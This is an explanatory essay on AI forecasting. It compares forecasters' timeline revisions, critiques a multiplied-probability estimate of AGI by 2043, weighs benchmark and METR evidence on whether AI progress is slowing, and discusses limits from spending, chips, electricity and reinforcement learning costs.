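Kokotajlo's forecasts have a reputation for moving back and forth. They have moved, but the milestone has changed too.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
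| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher, and AI reaches it when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's date moved from mid-2028 in April to the end of 2028 in August, but the later date was for a harder milestone, so his timeline did not lengthen. In August, the AI Futures Project described its timelines as having become slightly shorter.

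The mode also causes confusion with *AI 2027*, which got its name because 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and that other team members gave dates in the later 2020s or early 2030s. When the group lengthened its forecasts at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay from 2027. Kokotajlo's new date was "around 2030", but his earlier median was 2028, so his own forecast moved less than the report suggested.

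The forecast timelines then shortened considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In November, Lifland wrote that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly in response to one report. This shift of about three years is the cleanest comparison because the milestone stayed the same.

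### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has described in unusual detail how he revises his numbers. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45% that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

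He had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in 2025, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but there was no jump. METR's horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the historical 210 days but consistent with a one-time bump. He expected it to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would take about four years, until mid-2029, for AI to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks. For AI to reach that point by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three months to a year and a half after that.

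Cutting his probability from 25% to 15% roughly halved the odds, from 1:3 to 3:17. By Bayes' rule, this implies he thought the evidence was about half as likely if AI research will be automated by 2029 as it is if it won't be. A year without a jump made him doubt the fastest futures but hardly changed what he expected of the early 2030s. If automation hadn't happened by 2029, his yearly chance for the next four years was about 10% both before and after the revision.

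Greenblatt's yearly chance also rises over time, from about 5% before 2029 to 10% afterwards, whereas Alexander's falls. Greenblatt was mostly extrapolating a steady trend towards a threshold several years away, while Alexander gives much more weight to the possibility that AI is already close to it.

Adding up Greenblatt's stages, with his median of about two years for automating research engineering, gives a date of roughly 2032, but he put only a 45% probability on completing them by the start of 2033. As he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), such gaps arise because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and these chances accumulate. If two independent stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so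 the median for the whole is eleven years. For the same reason, the difference between two published medians is not a reliable estimate of how long the step between them will take. Greenblatt's medians for two of his later milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the step itself to take about 1.75 years if the first milestone comes before 2035.

By April 2026 he had changed direction and raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, according to the same Redwood Research post. Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also built software that let AI work for long periods on programming projects whose results are easy to check, and the AI completed work that would take a person many months. He had predicted that AI's time horizon on such projects would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks,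 but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

Part of the increase comes from an easier milestone. The probability is 30% for the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020, and about 26% for full automation. His median for the easier milestone was early 2031. His forecast was still cautious about the speed of research, at least by METR's later estimate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

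Greenblatt's probability for almost the same date went from 25% to 15% and back up to between 26% and 30% in about fifteen months. A forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes reverse direction, so these changes don't necessarily mean he was careless. If he could have predicted that his number would go back up, he should have raised it immediately. But the swings are large enough that other people should give any one of his figures little weight in their decisions. He says his views aren't very stable, and that in one week they moved a moderate amount just because he thought more. He still defends giving precise numbers, because he expects rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

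### Multiplying ten steps

Forecasters can also list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such AI must be in large-scale use by 2043.

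They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| AI equivalent to one person costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
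| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a much stricter definition than Alexander, whose definition requires neither robots nor widespread use. That explains some of the difference between their 0.4% and the figure of about 72% that his yearly rate implies for 2043, but probably not all of it. Their estimate is already down to 24% after the steps for algorithms and fast learning, before they account for cost, robots or chips.

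The 16% probability for running costs matters most. They estimated that the human brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of this. They also estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Someone who thinks AGI needs far less computation than a brain might give this step 80%, which would raise the final probability from 0.4% to 2%.

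Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps produces a low answer. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 60% give 0.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write "hard to say" beside their first two steps and give them 60% and 40%, the kind of middling probabilities people tend to choose when they don't know. But multiplying ten such probabilities implies that AGI almost certainly won't arrive. Small biases also compound. If each of the ten probabilities were a tenth larger (66% instead of 60%, for example), the answer would be 2.6 times as large.

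The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying their probabilities is still valid if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, but in practice it is very difficult to estimate them that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI research has an even chance of going well or badly over the next 20 years. If it goes well, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it goes badly, each has a 10% chance. Viewed alone, every step is 50% likely, and someone who multiplied those figures would get 0.1%. The correct answer is about 17%, because once a few steps have succeeded, research is almost certainly going well and the remaining steps become about 90% likely. To estimate the fifth step correctly, a forecaster has to imagine a world where brilliant, cheap AI and good robots already exist.

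Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but answer that their figures are truly conditional. They assume, for instance, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also think such a world would face higher risks of war and regulation, because governments would be alarmed, so conditioning lowers some of their numbers. This is a fair answer, but it is hard to check whether they adjusted their figures enough. Their 46% for chips and power seems low for a world that already has AI cheaper than a human worker, because investors would have an enormous incentive to build and the AI could help.

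Another problem is that AI might get around a step. If a step has a 40% chance of success and there is a 50% chance of some way around it if it fails, it blocks progress only 30% of the time, so it should count as 70%. For example, AI might never need to learn faster than people if many copies could each learn part of a job and share the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose general steps that don't assume any particular algorithm, and that their one firm assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary chips. Allowing a 50% chance of a way around each of the steps for fast learning, robots and chips would raise their estimate to about 1.5%, which is nearly four times as high but still far below the judges' range. A much higher estimate would also require disagreeing with them about running costs.

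Their title is still too confident, because the framework itself could be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is badly mistaken, and in that case AGI by 2043 is 10% likely (the bottom of the judges' range), the total is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.4%, and most of that comes from the doubt about the framework rather than from the ten steps.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a stall look almost impossible. For AI to go ten years without improving, larger training runs would have to stop helping, reinforcement learning would have to stop helping, researchers would have to find no better algorithms, and nothing new could take their place. If each of these four conditions is 50% likely, multiplying them gives about 6%, and splitting them into eight conditions at 50% each gives less than 1%. But like the ten steps to AGI, these conditions are correlated, since a collapse in funding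 could cause several of them at once. The same objection therefore applies to both calculations.

### Numbers close to zero

Some sceptics go much lower than 0.4% and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. They usually don't calculate this figure. A sceptic might look at what present methods do badly, conclude that AGI needs something quite different, and then compare AGI with a long shot, such as a minor-party candidate winning the US presidency. If AGI seems even less likely, the sceptic gives it a tiny probability. The comparison at least conveys a strength of feeling that "very unlikely" doesn't.

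A probability that small makes sense only if every route to AGI is very unlikely to succeed. Weaknesses in present methods count against only one route, and some little-known approach could replace those methods. In 2018, the kind of language model behind today's chatbots was the subject of a few research papers, and seven years later its successors were solving olympiad mathematics problems. Other ideas in AI took decades to produce results, so the next approach may not develop as quickly. But if there is a 5% chance that the right approach already exists somewhere, and a 5% chance that researchers could turn it into AGI by 2032, that route alone contributes 0.25%. The unpredictability of new science, which sceptics sometimes cite in reply, is a reason to be unsure how long a breakthrough would take, not to be almost certain that it won't come in time.

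A sceptic may also say that they are 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. The two figures are inconsistent. If the chance would be 10% in the case where the sceptic is wrong, the 5% possibility of being wrong alone adds 0.5% to the total, five times the claimed limit. To keep the total under 1 in 1,000, the sceptic would have to be at least 99% sure of the argument.

Very low probabilities are sometimes right. Almost any forecaster will give one if the deadline is close enough. At a rate of 6% a year, for example, the chance that AGI arrives within the next six days is about 1 in 1,000. Very low probabilities are also easier to defend if AGI is defined strictly. A sceptic may require AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and to handle new situations equally well. Under that definition, AI that did most office work by other means wouldn't count.

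## Whether measured AI progress is slowing

The broadest public measure of AI progress shows no slowdown up to November 2026, and METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that progress there has accelerated. The best evidence for a slowdown comes from real research tasks at OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could do reliably without help barely changed in the first seven months of 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

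Epoch AI finds that the record score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Aigazine, citing Epoch AI's data, gives the rates as 8.1 points a year before and 15.3 after. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

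That rate of 6 is lower than the old rate of 8.1. Progress with the older approach may have been slowing before the new one took over, or developers may have moved their best people to reasoning models.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which curve is fitted to the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests several curves, including a straight line and an ever-steeper hyperbola, on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to part of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attribute to reasoning models.

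An acceleration in 2024 doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2026. To check for one, one can draw a line that starts at the score of o1-mini, the first reasoning model, and rises 14 points a year, then compare later scores with it.

| Model | Date | Score | Line at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 140 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 |
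| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

The newest score is about 7 points above the line, or half a year ahead of it. The index rose by 20 points in a year, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI revises old scores slightly as it adds tests, and because single scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4). But even with a generous allowance for error, the scores show no sign of a slowdown.

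### Time horizons and the limit of the task suite

METR's time horizons rose quickly over the same period. Understanding AI gives the 50% horizons of several leading models, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
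| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR originally estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The shorter doubling times are imprecise. METR's earlier set of tasks had put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and changing the tasks can move a model's horizon by about a third.

The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, because METR has few of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The added tasks help measure horizons of a few hours, but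 METR still considers the suite unreliable above 16 hours, so models with horizons of 20 and 100 hours might get much the same result.

Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Someone who followed only the 80% figures in late 2025 could have concluded that progress had stalled. Naam reports in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that within about half a year, METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

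Naam also cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 8.1 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.4 months, close to METR's original estimate. At 14 points a year, it would double every 4.3 months, close to the recent pace. The two measures agree fairly well, though some of that agreement is expected because Epoch AI presumably derived the rule from the same models. They agree less on how much progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October, compared with 90% for the index in April.

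*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that if time horizons are doubling every 3.5 months, at least one of three things must be true: the pace will fall significantly in 2026 or 2027, the benchmarks will saturate without AGI, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. The index shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Saturation without AGI is harder to judge, because a saturated benchmark can't measure further change.

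### When tests run out

When a test is saturated, a flat line at the top of its chart is evidence of neither a stall nor hidden progress.

In mathematics, AI has gone from failing simple tests to solving previously unsolved problems. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and says that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He presumably means OpenAI's reported proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that another AI model had already disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years.

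These results show that AI is still improving at mathematics, but nobody can convert them into a rate of improvement, such as points per year. If AI solved no famous problem in 2027, the reason could be that progress had stalled or that the remaining problems were harder.

Models still have room to improve on some tests. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better at a task by attempting it repeatedly. The models they tested struggled. A slowdown would be easier to see on a test like this than on one where models already get nearly everything right, but performance on a single board game is weak evidence about AI in general.

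Scores also depend on how much computation the model can use and on the software around it, such as programs that let it run code, keep notes and check its answers. Better software or more computation can raise the score of an unchanged model, and poor software or too little computation can hide an improvement. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computation than ordinary users do. An evaluator should hold software and computation fixed to find out whether models are improving, but use the best software and the most computation available to find out what AI can do. A trend line that mixes the two kinds of result can bend even when the models' rate of improvement hasn't changed.

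### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Public measures of AI progress mostly cover released models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent 11 weeks examining data that included unreleased ones. Most of the staff on the project estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times as fast also plausible.

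The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The staff also had figures on training computation, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The 1.9 estimate depends heavily on a few unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, before these newer models raised it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't test these three. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

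*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. A slow starting period could explain some of this difference, since METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. For example, with invented numbers, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, while the industry as a whole used to gain 14, then Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.9, but its new pace is about 1.4 times the industry's old one.

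Even the lowest estimate in this range, 1.1, is slightly above the historical pace, so the claim that Anthropic hasn't slowed down on this kind of task is much safer than the claim that it has doubled its speed. But the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

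Faster progress could have an ordinary, temporary cause. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. METR is now confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. The remaining possible causes include AI's help with research, more staff, and a run of good ideas. METR's guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

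If the 80% is a share on a multiplicative scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts.

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. Research also needs computation for experiments, and writing code faster doesn't provide it. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have bothered with before.

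In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. If the relationship is a simple power law (an assumption that goes beyond the note), speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive, while a real twelvefold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 4. That is above even the high end of METR's range, so the polls are probably far too optimistic. But a 2.6-fold productivity gain would still be a big change. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for a similar quantity in spring 2026. Either AI's usefulness to researchers rose very quickly over the summer, or at least one of these estimates is wrong.

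### What Anthropic removed

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. It submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it cut most of METR's best evidence, including some of the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

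Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real drawback of disclosure, whether or not the redacted evidence was convincing.

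Anthropic's earlier statements are evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. In August, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

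The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic's public position in August therefore gives no support to the idea of a slowdown, since the company and METR disagreed only about whether progress had fully doubled in speed.

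METR is independent in some important ways. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's conclusion deserves a fair amount of weight, but it would deserve more if outsiders could see the data.

### OpenAI's research tasks

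Naam argues that progress has been flat, based on tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to AI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the length for July alone was much the same. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb, Naam calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on METR tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long.

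He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap is surely real, but a gap between two measures at one time doesn't show that either has stopped rising. His stronger evidence is that the 15-minute figure hardly changed for seven months.

OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours, however, doubled between March and October. If about one short task in seven fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a misunderstood instruction or missing access to a file, the 80% horizon can stay near 15 minutes while AI gets much better at long tasks. Researchers may also give the models harder tasks as the models improve, in which case an unchanged success rate would hide progress. OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same tasks to settle this.

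Naam's data end in July and his article predates METR's report, so he couldn't take the unreleased Anthropic models into account. He argues mainly against the claim that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway explosion, and his evidence counts far more against a sharp acceleration than for a stall. He thinks the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

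Some economic data also suggest that progress is flat. In July 2026, Noahpinion found no significant disruption to employment, and described productivity growth as decent but "nothing really amazing". Such figures are poor evidence about AI's abilities, and so is revenue. Todd argued in May that the apparent acceleration in AI companies' revenue came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and might fade now that Anthropic had caught up.

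The rising cost of progress is a more relevant warning. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Progress can continue at a steady pace as long as spending keeps up with these costs.

### Signs of a slowdown or a stall by late 2028

Two years of data on the Epoch index should be enough to tell a stall from continued growth. Each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 5 points. If the pace halved from 14 points a year to 7, the best score would be 7 points below the trend after one year, barely outside the error, and 14 points below it after two.

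The starting point also matters. The line that begins at o1-mini reaches about 195 in November 2028. Because the current record of 174 is already above that line, the index could rise by only 10 or 11 points a year from now on and still be on its long-run trend. Someone who measured from the record would call this a slowdown. With a margin of 5 points around the line and around the record, the possible results look like this:

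| Best score in November 2028 | Reading |
|---|---|
| Below 179 | Stall: no clear gain over 2026 |
| 179 to 190 | Slowdown |
| 190 to 200 | Steady growth at the rate since 2024 |
| Above 200 | Acceleration |

If progress returned to its pace before April 2024, the index would reach 190, exactly on the border, so some kinds of slowdown would still be in doubt even after two years. Lewis's objection that the units are uneven also applies to the middle rows of the table, but hardly to the first.

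A long wait for a new record would not be enough to show that progress is slowing. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-4 held the top of the index longer than any other model. It came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 13 months later.

A stall would be more convincing if METR's 80% horizon on its new, longer tasks stopped rising and AI also stopped improving on fixed sets of real research tasks and on tests that are far from saturated, such as EBR-bench. If only the 50% horizon or a few old benchmarks leveled off, the limits of the tests would be a more likely explanation than a stall.

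The best public scores could also stop rising because developers kept their strongest models private. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported him. If the companies acted on this, the public index might not rise for a year or more, even though the methods still worked. To distinguish this from a technical limit, forecasters would need to know whether companies had trained larger models and been disappointed, or had not trained them. Currently, only the companies and the few evaluators they give access to could answer that.

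## The argument that money, chips, power and data will run short

The inputs behind AI's recent progress have been multiplying every year and can't keep doing so for much longer. In an 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, Benjamin Todd concludes that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. He first published the argument in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

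Each tenfold increase in training computation has brought roughly the same gain in performance, so steady progress requires inputs to grow exponentially. Companies have managed this by spending more, taking a larger share of the world's advanced chips and hiring more researchers. They will soon be limited by the size of the chip industry, the power grid and the pool of talented people. AI could overcome these limits if its revenue paid for further growth, or if it took over part of the research. If neither happens by about 2028–2032, Todd expects progress to slow.

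On this view, the yearly chance of AGI is highest while inputs are growing fastest and drops afterwards. Unlike the drop in *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, this one would happen even if everyone knew that present methods were good enough.

The scenarios Todd describes, none of which is a stall, show that "AGI by 2030 or much slower progress" is slightly oversimplified. He gives 40% to his fast scenario and 30% to one in which AI misses the deadline but has transformative effects before 2036. If AI is almost good enough in 2030, slow progress could still get it there within a few years. The last 30% covers everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades while AI does only clearly defined tasks.

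The expected date of the limits has hardly changed since 2025, but Todd now worries more about chips than about training data, which his first version described as the most plausible obstacle to larger training runs.

### Money and chips

80,000 Hours breaks the fourfold yearly growth in training computation into a 2.5-fold rise in spending, a 1.3-fold gain from more powerful chips, and another 1.3-fold gain from adapting chips to AI work. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth.

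Companies can still afford the next increase in training scale. A training run at the scale current trends imply for 2028 would cost about $10 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, mostly in data centres and chips. According to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, analysts expect the large data-centre operators to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027.

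Another hundredfold increase in training computation would require trillions of dollars. If capital spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world economy. Investors would fund that only if AI earned trillions. The leading models now bring in about $100 billion a year, and Todd thinks revenue could reach the trillions in one to three years if it keeps growing as it has. Analysts' spending forecasts have so far been much too low, which is a reason for caution in predicting that the money will soon run out. Mint reports that their estimates of five companies' capital spending in the 2027 fiscal year have risen by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%.

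Chip production is harder to increase than funding. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and for years it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips. AI chip production could therefore grow much faster than total chip production, by displacing other chips. AI chips now take up about half of that advanced capacity, so after one more doubling their growth will depend on how quickly TSMC can build factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind required.

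Todd thinks ASML might be able to support growth in world chip production of at most 20% a year from 2029. He bases this on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a chip analysis firm, and notes that the AI Futures Project forecasts something similar. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient every year, computation would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year (1.2 × 1.3). Trillions in AI revenue could loosen this limit. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years, about a fifth of what the four technology companies plan to spend this year. The 20% figure comes from very few people, and the whole argument is sensitive to it.

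Memory chips are already scarce. In April 2026, Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. The chip designer Nvidia has responded by ordering years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Such orders should persuade manufacturers to expand production, so the memory shortage may well ease before lithography becomes the main limit.

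### Electricity, researchers and text

Todd calculates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold expansion by 2030 would raise this to 40%. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to 8.4%, the higher figure being implied by a report from the research organisation RAND. If RAND is right, a tenfold expansion would need most of the country's electricity. Developers could pay two or three times the normal price for power, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but building power plants takes time, skilled workers and permission.

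Permission is also becoming a serious obstacle for data centres. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* cites a Data Center Watch count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed roughly $200 billion worth of projects in the first half of 2026. In The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), UBS analysts estimate that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If capacity would otherwise have doubled that year (an invented figure), losing 30% of the additions would reduce growth to 70% and leave capacity about three months behind schedule, measured at the doubling pace. Several such years in a row would matter much more.

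Researchers could also run short. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more work, so a constant rate of algorithmic progress requires an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000, and few of those people could be as good as the first 300. Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can substitute for researchers by then.

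Human-written text once seemed likely to be the first input to run out. In 2025, Todd thought there was probably enough for the training runs that trends implied for 2028. He now considers the problem largely solved, because models can generate their own training data. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. It works less well for business strategy or writing, where judging an answer takes longer and costs more, though AI can do some of the grading. Good feedback has therefore partly replaced text as the scarce input, and collecting it takes computation.

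### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that using reinforcement learning as a substitute for text will soon become extremely expensive. He compares two ways of improving a reasoning model: giving it more reinforcement learning during training, or letting it use more computation each time it answers (inference). From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times more inference.

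OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising steadily each time reinforcement learning compute is multiplied. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take the model from 20% to 80%. Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* checks this against a chart for o3, where a similar increase takes accuracy from about 26% to 88%. Charts of inference compute show a comparable gain from a 100-fold increase. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves accuracy only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

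Developers could make these huge increases because reinforcement learning used almost no computation at first. Using ten times as much of it raises a model's total training computation by 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning now takes up most of the training computation at leading companies, so it can grow only as fast as the total. Another 10,000-fold increase would take just under six years if the total grows fivefold a year, and about 23 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

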